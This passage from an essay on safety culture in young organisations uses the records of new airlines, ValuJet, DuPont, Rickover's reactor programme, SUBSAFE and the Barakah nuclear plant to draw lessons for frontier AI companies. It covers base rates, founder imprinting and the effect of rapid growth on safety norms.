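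Other researchers counted lesser accidents, which are more common. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones from 1982 to 1985. Savage (1999) reports in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* that they looked at accidents, near collisions, inspection results and maintenance spending, and could not establish that the new airlines were worse on any of them. The new airlines' accident rate was higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, an article against bringing back regulation, quotes their finding that new entrants "if anything" spent more of their resources on maintenance.

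This result is less reassuring than it sounds. Accident rates varied so much among the 25 airlines that the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. An airline may also spend more on maintenance because its aircraft are old. And the new group included Braniff and Continental, two old airlines that had emerged from bankruptcy.

The economist William Evans argued that new airlines had fewer accidents than established ones, other things being equal. Rose calculates from his regression, which covered 105 carriers from 1971 to 1987, that the new airlines' accident rate was 44% of the established airlines' rate. Evans thought regulators might have been watching the new ones more closely.

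The US General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, made a larger count in *Aviation Safety* (1996), a study of airlines in their first five years of operation. Flight Safety Foundation's *Report Says Lapses in Oversight of New Airlines Illustrate "Long-standing Problems"* (1997) gives the figures. From 1990 to 1994, the accident rate per 100,000 departures was 0.60 for 79 new airlines and 0.36 for established ones. Nearly all of the excess came from new airlines that flew larger aircraft, which had four accidents when the established rate would have produced about one. New commuter airlines, which flew small aircraft on short routes, had almost exactly the same accident rate as established ones.

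In a rough comparison for 1991 to 1995, Savage found that new jet airlines had 50% more accidents and incidents per departure than established ones, but the new airlines' pilots broke air traffic rules less often. An incident is a lesser event, such as an engine fault, that could affect safety.

A later study by Flores at San Jose State University found the reverse of the usual pattern. Learmount reports in *Study highlights superior strategy and organisation* that from 2000 to 2004, the four largest low-cost airlines had half the accident rate of the five largest mainline ones. Flores credited their simpler organisations and their modern fleets, each with a single type of aircraft. However, low-cost airlines are not necessarily new. Southwest had been flying since 1971, and many of the weaker newcomers of the 1980s had gone out of business.

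| Source | Years | Measure, per million flights | New | Established | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Higgins, as reported by Rose | 1979–86 | Death risk | 1.15 | 0.085 | 14 |
| Oster and Zorn | 1979–85 | Fatal accidents | 0.90 | 0.22 | 4 |
| Oster and Zorn | 1979–85 | All accidents | 3.31 | 2.42 | 1.4 |
| GAO, larger aircraft | 1990–94 | All accidents | 13.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| GAO, commuter airlines | 1990–94 | All accidents | 4.8 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
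| Savage, jet airlines | 1991–95 | Accidents and incidents | 75.9 | 50.5 | 1.5 |
| Flores, as reported by Learmount | 2000–04 | All accidents | 2.38 (low-cost) | 4.98 (mainline) | 0.5 |

If firms became careful only through their own losses, new airlines should have much higher accident rates than established ones in every comparison. They do in several, and the relative difference is largest for the worst accidents, which matter most. But new commuter airlines did as well as old ones, and most of the new jet carriers of the 1980s never killed a passenger. In a later set of slides, Oster (2012) still thought the numbers were too small for a firm judgement, but saw no large effect.

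### ValuJet

ValuJet, which started flying in 1993, grew from two aircraft to 47 in two years and hired other companies to do its heavy maintenance. Its incident rate was 40% above average, but until the end of 1994 FAA inspectors checked it only about a third as often as they checked large new airlines in general.

The warnings then accumulated quickly. One detailed FAA inspection found 35 violations. Another, in September 1995, found 58 violations and no programme for continuously checking whether the airline's maintenance was working. A special review listed 130 findings in a preliminary report dated 6 May 1996.

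Five days later ValuJet's Flight 592 left Miami with chemical oxygen generators in its hold. These canisters supply passengers' emergency masks, and once triggered they get hot enough to start a fire. The aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing all 110 people on board.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed three organisations. The maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had not properly packed or labelled the canisters. ValuJet had failed to supervise SabreTech. The FAA had not required smoke detectors or fire suppression in that kind of hold, even though oxygen generators had caused fires before. ValuJet had a policy against carrying hazardous materials but had not made sure that its own and its contractors' staff knew about it.

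FAA officials thought new airlines were expanding their fleets faster than they could train staff and maintain aircraft, a description that fits ValuJet well. The FAA's inspections had not kept pace either. After the ValuJet crash, the agency set up a national team to help vet new airlines and promised to supervise them more closely for their first five years. ValuJet stopped flying in June 1996, resumed that September and took the name AirTran the following year.

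ValuJet was not typical of new airlines. The Department of Transportation pointed out in its reply to the GAO that 41 of the 79 new airlines had no accidents or incidents in the period, and another 17 had only one incident. The other 21 had most of the accidents and incidents.

### What comes with being new

ValuJet was a young company, but it was also growing fast, relying on contractors and flying old aircraft. A fair test of whether an airline's age affects its safety would compare new and old airlines that were alike in these other ways. Nobody has managed this because there are so few accidents.

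According to GAO figures, new airlines had 5.4 incidents per 100,000 departures in their first year, the same as established airlines. The rate doubled to 10.8 in the third year and fell back to 5.5 by the fifth. If inexperience were the main problem, the first year would probably be the worst, so this pattern looks more like the effect of growth.

This comparison isn't proof, because different airlines make up each year's figures and the worst may have closed before their fifth year. Incidents also go unreported, perhaps most often at companies that have only just set up a reporting system. The small group of new airlines with larger aircraft still had a high incident rate in its fifth year. Fast growth also doesn't always lead to passenger deaths. People Express, one of the fastest-growing airlines of the 1980s, had none in its 523,311 flights in Higgins's data.

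Experience probably helps airlines avoid the worst accidents. Rose found that airlines with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents and fewer incidents, although the effect on total accidents was weak or absent. Oster and Zorn found that new carriers had 0.60 pilot-error accidents per million departures, compared with 0.16 at trunk lines, but their other figures imply that the new carriers' rate reflects just two accidents, which is weak evidence that inexperience was to blame.

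The effect of weak finances is harder to separate from the effect of being new. The GAO named weak finances as a possible cause of new airlines' safety problems, and Rose found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, at least among small and medium-sized ones.

The commuter airlines show how much outsiders can improve safety. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules on their pilots, training and maintenance. Passenger deaths per million boardings then fell by half, from 2.65 in 1970–78 to 1.27 in 1979–85. Among the smallest airlines the rate fell from 13.3 to 4.1, while among the 20 largest it barely changed, probably because they already worked to similar standards. Some of the improvement may be due to better aircraft, since commuter airlines were replacing piston engines with more reliable turboprops. Rose also mentions small airlines that flew as partners of the established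 carrier Allegheny. Their safety record from 1970 to 1980 matched that of the jet airlines, although commuter flying in general was much more dangerous at the time. These companies had not needed crashes of their own to reach that standard, but they did have an experienced airline overseeing them.

### What a clean record proves

A new company's lack of serious accidents is stronger evidence of safety the more chances it has had to have one.

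Suppose a new airline has made 100,000 flights without a fatal accident. If the true chance of a fatal accident on each flight is p, the chance of completing n flights without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np ≈ 3. After n flights with no fatal accidents, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For this airline, the upper limit is about 3 fatal accidents per 100,000 flights.

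For this airline, 3/n is about 1 in 33,000. That is 26 times the death risk of the new carriers in Higgins's study and over 300 times that of the established ones. The airline is probably much safer than this, but it has flown too little to show it. To show that it is as safe as the established carriers, it would need about 32 million flights without a fatal crash. All the established carriers in the study combined made only about 40 million flights in ten years.

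Incidents are more informative because they are more common. At the established airlines' rate, 100,000 flights should produce about five incidents. If the new airline reports none, either it is unusually safe or its staff are not reporting incidents.

The rule also assumes that every flight carries the same risk. ValuJet's early flights, when it had two aircraft, were poor evidence of how safe it would be with 47.

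### From a base rate to one company

A clean record proves little about a new company, so an outsider needs another way to judge it. One way is to start with a base rate, which is how common a strong safety culture is among similar companies, and adjust it for what is known about this one. The percentages in the next example are invented.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 new companies have a strong safety culture and 80 have a weak one, and that 90% of the strong companies have a written safety policy and 60% of the weak ones do. Then 66 companies have a policy, 18 of them strong and 48 weak. Learning that a company has a policy therefore raises the probability that its safety culture is strong only from 20% to 27%.

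Suppose half of 20 strong companies have delayed a profitable launch because of a safety concern, but only 10% of 80 weak ones have. That is ten strong companies and eight weak ones, so a company that has delayed a launch for this reason has a 56% chance of being strong.

| Evidence (invented figures) | Strong companies | Weak companies | Estimate if present | Estimate if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
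| Written safety policy | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Delayed a profitable launch | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |

Evidence counts for more when strong companies show it much more often than weak ones do. Strong companies are 1.5 times as likely as weak ones to have the policy and 5 times as likely to have delayed a launch. A policy is easy to write, so many weak companies have one, but a company without one should worry people. A company that has never delayed a launch should lose credit only if it has had a good reason to delay one.

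The same calculation can be applied to a clean record. Suppose strong airlines have the same death risk as Higgins's established carriers, and weak ones the same as the new carriers. About 99% of the strong airlines and 89% of the weak ones would complete 100,000 flights without a major crash. A clean record over that many flights would therefore raise the estimated probability that an airline is strong from 20% to 22%.

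The policy and the delay are probably not independent evidence, because a company that delays launches is likely to have written down when it will do so. If they were independent, a company with both would have a 65% chance of being strong. The actual chance is probably lower, because the policy adds less once the delay is known.

The estimate also depends on the base rate. With a base rate of 5%, a delayed launch raises the estimate to only 21%, but with a base rate of 50%, it raises it to 83%. The airline studies can't supply the base rate because they counted accidents and did not measure safety cultures. They can suggest how worried to be about new firms in general, if airlines are a reasonable comparison.

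### Are airlines a fair comparison for AI companies?

New airlines and frontier AI companies both compete with richer rivals, grow quickly and can harm people who can't check how careful the companies are. But most of the differences between them suggest that it was easier for the airlines to be safe.

Before its first flight, a new airline has to show the government that its managers are competent and that its aircraft, manuals and pilots meet federal standards. It can buy a type of aircraft that other airlines have flown for years and hire pilots who have flown it. An AI company in the United States needs no comparable licence to release its first model, and it builds a product that nobody has used before.

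Airlines also make so many flights that even a small one soon has a record of incidents to study. A frontier AI company might release only 20 major models over several years, each different from the last. If none caused a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe per release could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Counting each conversation as a trial would give a much lower figure, but conversations are not independent trials because a dangerous flaw in a model may affect millions of them at once.

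A small airline can also do only limited damage. Savage estimated that new carriers' poorer safety record in the 1990s led to only about 1.3 extra deaths a year, because they made about 2% of the large airlines' departures. An AI company with a small market share could still release a model that harms people who were never its customers.

AI companies have some advantages over start-up airlines. The leading ones have far more money, and they can sometimes withdraw or change a model within hours. These advantages help most with problems that appear early and least with irreversible harm.

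The most important difference may be the age of the industry. New airlines in the 1980s joined a mature industry, whereas even the established AI companies are young. Higgins's figures for earlier decades show how much this can matter. From 1957 to 1961, the death risk on the leading American airlines was 1 in 988,000 flights, about the same as the 1 in 855,000 for the new carriers of the 1980s, although the leading airlines already had decades of experience. By the 1980s the leading airlines had become ten times safer, as their aircraft, training and rules improved.

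So the factor of four to twelve between new and old airlines is probably too hopeful a guide to how a new AI company would compare with a mature one. Other young technology firms, such as self-driving car makers, are a closer match but have much shorter records. Someone unsure which group to use might reasonably put the base rate anywhere from 10% to 40%. In the invented example, one delayed launch would then raise the estimate to between 36% and 77%. Three such delays, if they really were independent, would raise it above 90% from either starting point.

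## How founders shape a firm's habits and what growth does to them

New airlines could copy many of their habits from an already mature industry. In an industry without established habits, founders have to supply more of their firm's habits themselves.

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, in *Social structure and organizations* (2000, first published in 1965), argued that organisations keep features of the period in which they were founded. Later researchers called this imprinting, meaning the lasting effect of the people, ideas and conditions present at an organisation's founding. Stinchcombe was thinking mainly of whole types of organisation, but the idea also applies to single firms. The first employees divide up the work, hire people who suit that division, and build further jobs around it, so after a few years, changing one of those jobs means changing several others.

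Stinchcombe also claimed that new organisations fail more often than old ones, which he called the liability of newness. *Liability of Newness* quotes one of his reasons, that their members have new roles "which have to be learned". Another is that they have to rely on strangers. By failure he meant closing down, not accidents, but both problems could plausibly affect safety. In a start-up of twelve people, whoever is awake deals with a breakdown, which works well until two of them each assume the other has checked the backup. An employee who wants to admit a mistake to a manager she met last month has to guess how he will react.

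A founder therefore has the most influence over habits at the time when her staff have the least reason to trust one another.

### What founders in Silicon Valley had in mind

The best evidence on imprinting in young companies comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which James Baron and Michael Hannan started in 1994 and worked on with Diane Burton. They studied 173 Silicon Valley technology firms with at least ten employees. Nearly all were under about ten years old, and the typical firm was six. Interviewers asked a founder of each firm what organisational model, if any, they had in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present.

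The founders' answers differed on why employees would stay, how the firm would control their work, and what it would look for when hiring. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) sorted the answers into five models. The counts below cover the 153 firms with enough information and include near matches.

| Model | What the founder intended | Firms that began with it | Firms that still had it |
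|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work, control by colleagues, hiring for skills | 50 | 26 (52%) |
| Commitment | Family-like loyalty, control by colleagues, hiring for fit | 21 | 15 (71%) |
| Star | Interesting work, professional independence, hiring for potential | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| Autocracy | Pay, control by the boss in person, hiring for skills | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work, control by formal procedures, hiring for skills | 9 | 6 (67%) |

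The other 48 founders had ideas that fitted none of the five.

These figures show that founders leave a real but limited imprint on their firms. Fifteen of the 21 firms that began with the commitment model still had it, and only five of the other 132 firms had adopted it. But 46 of the 105 firms that began with a recognisable model had abandoned it, and most of them were less than ten years old. Keeping the founder in charge also seems to help preserve the model. Among the firms that supplied data on staff turnover, 57% of those still run by a founder had changed nothing about their model, compared with 23% of those run by someone else. Some of that gap may come from faulty memory, because founders who are still in charge may believe they always wanted what the company now does.

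Two other findings are harder to explain by faulty memory. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996), which used the first 100 firms, found that the founder's model predicted which personnel policies a firm adopted and when, and how soon it appointed a full-time personnel manager. The founder's model also predicted how many managerial and administrative staff a firm had years later, while the current chief executive's model did not. If people had been inventing a past to match the present, the chief executive's model should have been the better predictor.

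Firms that changed their model lost more people. In the simplest regression in *Labor Pains*, a firm that had changed nothing would lose about 7% of its staff a year, and one that had changed in all three ways would lose about 21%. (The paper gives the gap as four points, but the regression used square roots, and squaring the difference between two square roots understates the gap.) Long-serving employees, whose loss would most hurt a company that relies on memory to stay careful, seem to have been the most likely to leave. For each further change in the model, the share of staff with at least five years' service was about five points lower, even after allowing for recent turnover.

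*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) looked at the firms' survival and financial value. Rigoglioso (2007), who summarised the research for Stanford's business school, reported that firms that had changed their model were three times as likely to fail and had long-term stock valuations nearly six times lower. Replacing the founding chief executive with an outsider did not by itself significantly raise the risk of failure.

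The true harm from changing employment models is probably smaller than this. Some founders told the researchers that they had switched to tighter controls because investors demanded it when money was short. Firms short of money are already more likely to fail, whatever they do to their employment model. The researchers also couldn't date the changes, so some firms may have changed their model because people had left. Baron and colleagues call their findings on the effects of change suggestive rather than definitive.

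The project measured how companies managed their employees, not how safe they were, so its results don't show that a founder who cares about safety will have a careful company six years later. They do make that more believable, because one of the three dimensions was how a firm controls its work, which affects who can stop a launch. But safety norms could easily fade faster than employment practices. A growing company hires someone every week and so keeps practicing its way of hiring, but it may have to stop a profitable launch only once a year, and most of its staff will not be present for that decision.

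### Gunpowder on the Brandywine

Schein, whose three levels of culture separate what members say from what they assume, thought that founders pass on norms mostly through their behaviour. Staff notice what a founder asks about and checks, how she reacts in a crisis, what she spends money on, and whom she hires, promotes and dismisses. Written statements of values, which would include the founding documents of AI companies, can only reinforce these signals. If a founder asks about the launch date every Monday and about safety once a quarter, her staff will conclude that the launch date matters more to her.

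Éleuthère Irénée du Pont, who founded the DuPont company as a gunpowder maker, is the favourite example of a founder whose actions showed that safety mattered. He had learned the trade at the French government's powder works under the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, and in 1802 he founded his own mills on Brandywine Creek in Delaware. He built many of the mills with three thick stone walls, a light roof and a light front wall facing the creek, so that an explosion would blow out over the water instead of into the next building. He chose this design before any of his workers had been killed, although it cost more than building sheds.

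He also lived on the hillside above the mills, close enough for an explosion to damage his house, and he and his relatives worked in the powder yards. The company had written safety rules by 1811. According to its own histories, nobody could enter a new or rebuilt mill until a member of management had run it himself. Companies like to tell such stories about their founders, so this one deserves some caution, but the family was in real danger. An explosion in 1818 injured du Pont's wife. Another killed his son Alexis in 1857, and his grandson Lammot died in a nitroglycerine explosion in New Jersey in 1884.

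Du Pont's reaction to accidents also fits Schein's list. He rebuilt the mills, and the company gave pensions to the widows of men who died in them. His sons and grandsons learned the work in the yards before they ran the business, so they had worked near the gunpowder themselves.

The accidents continued anyway. A major explosion in 1815 killed nine workers, and the one in 1818 killed more than thirty. By the usual count, the Brandywine mills had 288 explosions before they closed in 1921, about one every five months, which killed 228 people in total. Black powder explodes when a spark reaches it, and no arrangement of walls and rules could prevent every spark. The walls probably limited the damage, since the explosions killed fewer than one person each on average.

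DuPont is therefore fair evidence that a founder can take expensive precautions before his own company has hurt anyone. It is weaker evidence that the precautions worked, because we would need to compare DuPont with other powder makers of the time, and many of those closed before they could produce company histories. The founder's example also did not protect everyone two centuries later. DuPont was famous for safety and sold advice on it to other companies when a chemical leak at its plant in La Porte, Texas, killed four workers in November 2014.

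Du Pont's most persuasive signal is hard for an AI company to copy, because a chief executive who releases a dangerous model is usually in no more danger than anyone else. Her staff will have to judge her by what she can still control, which includes what she asks about, whom she promotes and what she pays for.

### When most of the staff are new

These signals are strongest in a company small enough for everyone to see the founder at work. Suppose a firm has 100 people, triples its staff every year, and nobody leaves. After one year it has 300 people, two thirds of whom have been there for less than a year. After two years it has 900, with the same share of newcomers, and the original staff make up one ninth of the company.

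The firm's habits are harder to pass on in the second year than in the first. In the first year, two newcomers arrive for every original employee, and they can learn the habits from someone who helped form them. In the second year the ratio is the same, but two thirds of the existing staff are recent arrivals themselves, so most newcomers learn how the company treats danger from people who learned it only months earlier.

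In general, if staff numbers grow by a factor g each year and a fraction d of the existing staff leave, the share of people who have been there for at least t years is

((1 − d) / g)^t

The firms in the Stanford study lost about 13% of their staff a year on average. If a firm with that loss rate tripled in size every year, its original employees would make up 8% of the staff after two years, compared with 11% if none of them had left. Doubling the loss rate to 26% would lower their share only to 6%. In a firm that did not grow at all, losing 13% a year would still leave them at 76% of the staff after two years. In a firm that triples every year, hiring therefore reduces the original employees' share much more than departures do.

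Coal mines give a rough idea of what growth could do to caution. Mines took extra care after a fatal accident, but the effect was gone after five years, and Madsen suspected that it faded as workers left. At the industry's turnover of 37% a year, only about 10% of the workers who remembered the accident would still be there by then, assuming the mine stayed the same size and everyone was equally likely to leave. In a company that triples its staff every year, the original employees make up about 11% of the workforce after two years, even if none of them leave.

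Tripling is a realistic assumption, since ValuJet's fleet grew faster than that. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, wrote that the company had a little over 1,000 people when he joined and more than 3,000 when he left. By then he was in the top 30% by length of service. If nobody had left, he would have been in the top third, so perhaps a tenth of the people who were there when he joined had gone.

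Early employees' shrinking share of headcount can exaggerate how much of the culture is lost, because some people have more influence than others. If the original 100 employees run most of the departments in a company of 900, their habits may survive well, which is why Schein puts so much weight on promotion. The newcomers may also be more careful than the founders. An AI company whose first employees were all researchers would probably gain from hiring people who had run a nuclear plant, if the researchers listened to them. But a culture will not persist without effort while the company grows, because employees have to teach it to two newcomers at a time, every year, while also doing their jobs.

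### How long does a late change take?

Some writers who compare AI companies with high reliability organisations conclude that a small company should fix its safety norms straight away. They argue that moving carefully is annoying, and that people who don't believe in the danger will find ways round the rules. A large company has more such people. If it pauses a project, it also has to find other work for hundreds of employees and reassure them that they will keep their jobs, while its best researchers can leave for a rival that has not paused. A company that waits until its models are dangerous to start changing its habits may therefore finish too late.

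Around 2007, some American health care organisations, embarrassed by how often they accidentally killed patients, set out to copy the methods of nuclear aircraft carriers. One was Genesis Health System, based in Iowa, which served five hospitals. It reported that its rate of serious safety events fell over about eight years, during which it retrained managers and tried to change the culture throughout the organisation.

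That is weak evidence for a general rule. Genesis reported its own results and did not make clear what it counted as a serious safety event. Without similar hospitals for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the programme and how much from better medicine or from staff reporting fewer events. Even if the whole improvement was real, eight years is how long one organisation took, and another might need three years or twenty.

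Other cases don't narrow the range much. The US Navy had heavy aircraft losses in 1954 and its carriers won praise about three decades later, but its ships and aircraft also changed in that time. Commuter airlines became much safer within seven years of the FAA's stricter rules, though better engines contributed. The American nuclear industry set up its inspection body within months of Three Mile Island, but changing how plant operators work takes much longer.

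A hospital may also be easier to change than an AI company. Its staff can see when a patient dies, and none of them wants that. People at an AI company may disagree about whether a given model is dangerous, and they may not find out who was right for years. Several years is a reasonable guess for how long a large organisation takes to change, but the hospital graph provides very little support for it.

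Growth is a better reason to start early, and it doesn't depend on the eight years. A founder who wants a new norm in a company of 100 has to persuade 100 people. If she waits two years while the company triples each year, she has to persuade 900, including 800 who joined when the company didn't have that norm. The Stanford results suggest that some of the longest-serving employees will leave when she changes the terms.

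### Habits that suit a laboratory

Setting norms early helps only if they are the right norms, and the habits a company forms in its early work may be wrong for what it does later. A small team that runs a website can sensibly release code quickly and repair whatever breaks, because a broken page does little harm. The same team would need different habits to train a powerful AI model.

Founders tend to organize a firm on a model they already know. Under the star model, a firm hires brilliant people and trusts them to supervise themselves. In the Stanford sample, 42% of the firms in medical technology or research began with this model, compared with under 2% of the others. Baron and colleagues point out that it closely resembles academic science, where many of these founders had worked. The model is good for making discoveries, and it suits a young AI laboratory in which one researcher can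 stop her own experiment. It works less well for a service with millions of users, where an engineer has to follow a procedure she did not write, leave notes for the next shift and let a colleague check work that she is sure is correct.

Hannan saw the same problem in business. He told Rigoglioso that firms run on formal procedures or close supervision do better once they are large, but that "making the transition" from the star or commitment model is dangerous. None of the 21 firms that began with the commitment model had moved to bureaucracy. One firm in the turnover data had gone from star to bureaucracy, and its turnover was among the highest in the study, though a single firm proves little. If safety norms behave like employment models, a strong imprint will preserve unsuitable habits as much as good ones.

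A founder could avoid the transition by starting with formal procedures. One chief executive in the Stanford study began by writing an employee handbook. In its first year, her firm also introduced written performance reviews and regular company-wide meetings, although it had fewer than 50 people and had hardly grown. It was still too small to need some of these systems. Few of her employees left, and firms that began with formal procedures generally had low turnover if they kept them. But Hannan's later work found that bureaucratic and autocratic firms failed most often and gained value most slowly, so a founder who prepares this way may lose to a less formal rival before the procedures are of any use.

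Companies that design computer chips build something new each time, as AI companies do, and a serious fault can cost them enormous sums. As a compromise, many let their designers work fairly freely but give a separate team, sometimes larger than the design team, the job of finding as many important faults as it can before production. An AI company could do the same while still small, provided that the second team's findings could delay a release.

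The norms most worth setting early are probably the few that a company will need at any size, such as not punishing people who report their own mistakes and holding up a launch until any unexplained test result has been explained. Detailed procedures will have to change as the company grows, and founders can say so when they hire. Baron and colleagues suspected that changing a firm's organizational model drove out senior staff partly because it broke their unwritten agreement with the founders. If so, an engineer who joins a company of 30 people knowing that formal launch reviews will begin at 200 has less reason to resign when they do. Nobody seems to have tested this, but founders could try it with little effort.

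## Building safety before the first accident by learning from others

In the 1950s, different parts of the US Navy were responsible for the reactors and the hulls of nuclear submarines, and a failure in either could kill the crew. The reactor engineers imposed strict discipline before any of their reactors had an accident. The people responsible for hulls and seawater pipes adopted comparable rules only after a submarine sank with 129 people on board. Because both groups served the same navy and worked on the same ships, comparing them is an unusually fair test of whether an organization needs an accident before it takes safety seriously.

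### Rickover's reactors

Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, trained at the government's nuclear laboratory in Oak Ridge after the Second World War. He later founded the Navy's reactor programme, Naval Reactors, and ran it for 34 years. Its first submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in 1955.

NASA (2003) described the programme in detail. The agency's safety staff had begun comparing methods with the Navy in August 2002 and had not finished when *Columbia* broke up.

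According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster*, the programme chooses and trains people with unusual care. Every officer who wants to operate a reactor interviews with at least two senior engineers and then with the director, a four-star admiral, who makes the final decision. Operators train for more than a year before they qualify. Engineers at headquarters spend six months at a reactor school so that they all understand reactors in the same way.

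A project manager cannot make a critical decision without the agreement of every technical manager whose system it affects. The managers' responsibilities overlap on purpose, so the people in charge of pumps, the fluid system and that particular ship all learn about a faulty pump. The main contractors earn a fixed fee with no bonuses, which gives them little reason to rush.

The director gets much of his news by letter. The heads of field offices write to him every two weeks, and the captains of nuclear ships write every month during maintenance and every quarter otherwise. If nobody objects to a proposal, managers must still make sure that someone examines it critically.

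The Navy's Naval Reactors program trains its staff on other organizations' accidents, including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the 1961 explosion of a small Army reactor in Idaho. One of its seminars covers the loss of *Challenger* and draws on Diane Vaughan's book. In May 2003, three and a half months after *Columbia* broke up, 15 senior NASA managers attended the seminar's 143rd session.

By then the programme had run reactors in 210 ships for more than 5,400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident. NASA relied on what Naval Reactors told it, and the Navy's own head of reactor safety checked the account, so NASA's assessment was not independent. The record is also weaker evidence than it looks. The world's commercial reactors had run for about 11,000 reactor-years by 2003, with two very serious accidents, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. At that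 rate, the Navy would have had about one such accident on average, and a 37% chance of none. The comparison is rough because naval reactors are smaller and work in harsher conditions.

Rickover set his standards before his own organisation had hurt anyone with a reactor, though the effect of those standards is less clear than their timing. Other organisations had already had accidents. Experiments at Los Alamos that briefly went out of control had killed two scientists in 1945 and 1946. When a Canadian research reactor at Chalk River partly melted in December 1952, one of Rickover's young officers, Jimmy Carter, led a team that helped to take it apart. Rickover's programme is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that an organisation needs an accident of its own to build a safety culture, but it doesn't show that he could have done the same if nobody had ever been hurt.

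### The loss of *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963 USS *Thresher*, the first of a new class of submarine, sank during a deep test dive off New England. The admiral in charge of the technical rules for submarine safety later told Congress what the Navy thinks happened (Sullivan, 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). A pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment and the reactor shut down. Ice then blocked the pipes used to blow water out of the ballast tanks, and the submarine was too heavy to rise.

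*Thresher* had about 3,000 joints of the suspect type. At its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found 14% substandard. If the rest were similar, *Thresher* went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

Within two months the Navy had created a programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only what keeps the water out and what brings the submarine back to the surface. Inspectors certify a part based on signed records of the work and the tests, and they refuse if the records are missing, no matter who did the work or how well. One office sets the technical rules, a second manages cost and schedule, and a third audits the work. Each is independent of the others. Every year staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened.

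According to NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs SUBSAFE, the United States lost 16 submarines outside combat between the start of the First World War and 1963. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. This comparison overstates the programme's effect, because most of the 16 sank before 1946. From 1946 to 1963 the Navy lost three, or one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been far below 1%. Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation for the improvement, although better designs and a smaller fleet must account for some of it.

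SUBSAFE decayed, as NASA's reforms did. In the mid-1980s Navy auditors found faults in certified work, and a senior review group concluded that there was "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy gave its safety auditors an independent office and tightened the programme, although it had not lost a certified submarine. The *Challenger* accident added urgency, so the Navy was again learning partly from another organisation.

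The hull rules are a clear case of reform after an accident. But the Navy had lost about 15 submarines outside combat before *Thresher* without setting up anything like SUBSAFE, so losing a submarine did not guarantee reform. The reactor rules suggest that reform didn't require a loss, either. The most likely reason for the difference is that reactors were new and frightening, whereas submariners had lived with leaking pipes for half a century. Rickover also controlled everything to do with the reactors, while the Navy's ship bureau and its shipyards shared responsibility for the pipes.

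The accident also had lessons for Rickover's side of the submarine. *Thresher*'s crew could not restart the reactor in time, and the Navy later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

### Which of Rickover's powers can a founder copy?

A founder could copy his methods without great difficulty. The company in the earlier example grows from 100 people to 900 in two years. If its founder interviewed two finalists for each of the 800 new jobs, for half an hour each, the interviews would take her about eight hours a week. She could also ask every team leader for a letter every two weeks, require engineers' agreement for decisions that affect their systems, and pay no bonuses for early launches.

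His independence is much harder to copy. Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then controlled American nuclear technology. When the Navy tried to retire him in 1953, Congress intervened. His successors serve eight-year terms, the longest fixed term in the American armed forces. His only customer could not buy its reactors anywhere else, so even with the Soviet Navy as a rival, he could not lose that customer by being late. A founder with investors and competitors could lose her job, her funding or her market during a long delay.

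Relying on one powerful person is also risky. Rickover was famously harsh, and people who fear their boss have a reason to hide mistakes. Dozens of people wrote to him separately, which made mistakes harder to hide, but this worked only because he wanted to know about them. A company that gave the same powers to someone who cared less about safety would be worse off than one run by a committee.

### Countries building their first reactor

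A country that has never had a nuclear power plant is in a position similar to a new company's. Its operators have no accidents of their own to learn from, and its regulator is also new.

The IAEA's 2012 guidance, *Safety Culture in Pre-operational Phases of Nuclear Power Plant Projects*, starts with the period before a country has decided to build a plant. It stresses the choice of the first leaders, because many of the people who design and build a plant go on to operate or regulate one. It also explains that caution is hard to learn on a building site because everyone notices a missed deadline at once, while a mistake that affects nuclear safety may stay hidden until the plant has been running for years. At one site, builders stored major components so badly that they corroded, and the operators later had to do extra checks on them.

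Lessons from other organizations' failures are easy to ignore. In 1984 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) listed the problems on several American nuclear construction projects, including inexperienced owners, poor control of contractors and false confidence after earlier successes. In 2006 the Finnish regulator found many of the same problems at a construction site in Finland, which had been running reactors since the 1970s. Finnish utilities had access to the American findings and knew how to operate a plant, but this did not prepare them well enough to build one.

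The United Arab Emirates ordered four South Korean reactors in 2009 for Barakah, on the Gulf coast, and hired experienced people to oversee and run them. William Travers, the first head of its regulator, had held the top staff job at the NRC. Mark Reddemann, who led the operating company, Nawah, when the first reactor started, had run an American nuclear utility. A board of foreign experts reviewed the programme twice a year until October 2017, according to *International Advisory Board*, a page by ENEC, the state company that owns the plant. The board's chairman, Hans Blix, had led the IAEA at the time of Chernobyl.

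In September 2017, when the first reactor was 96% complete, a visiting team from the IAEA spent two and a half weeks at Barakah. Its members had about 430 years of nuclear experience between them. They thought the managers were committed to safety, but they raised 21 issues. Among the most important were these:

- The programme for getting managers out to observe work was not effective enough.
- The plant needed to supervise its maintenance contractors better.
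- It had yet to complete its programme for regularly checking equipment.
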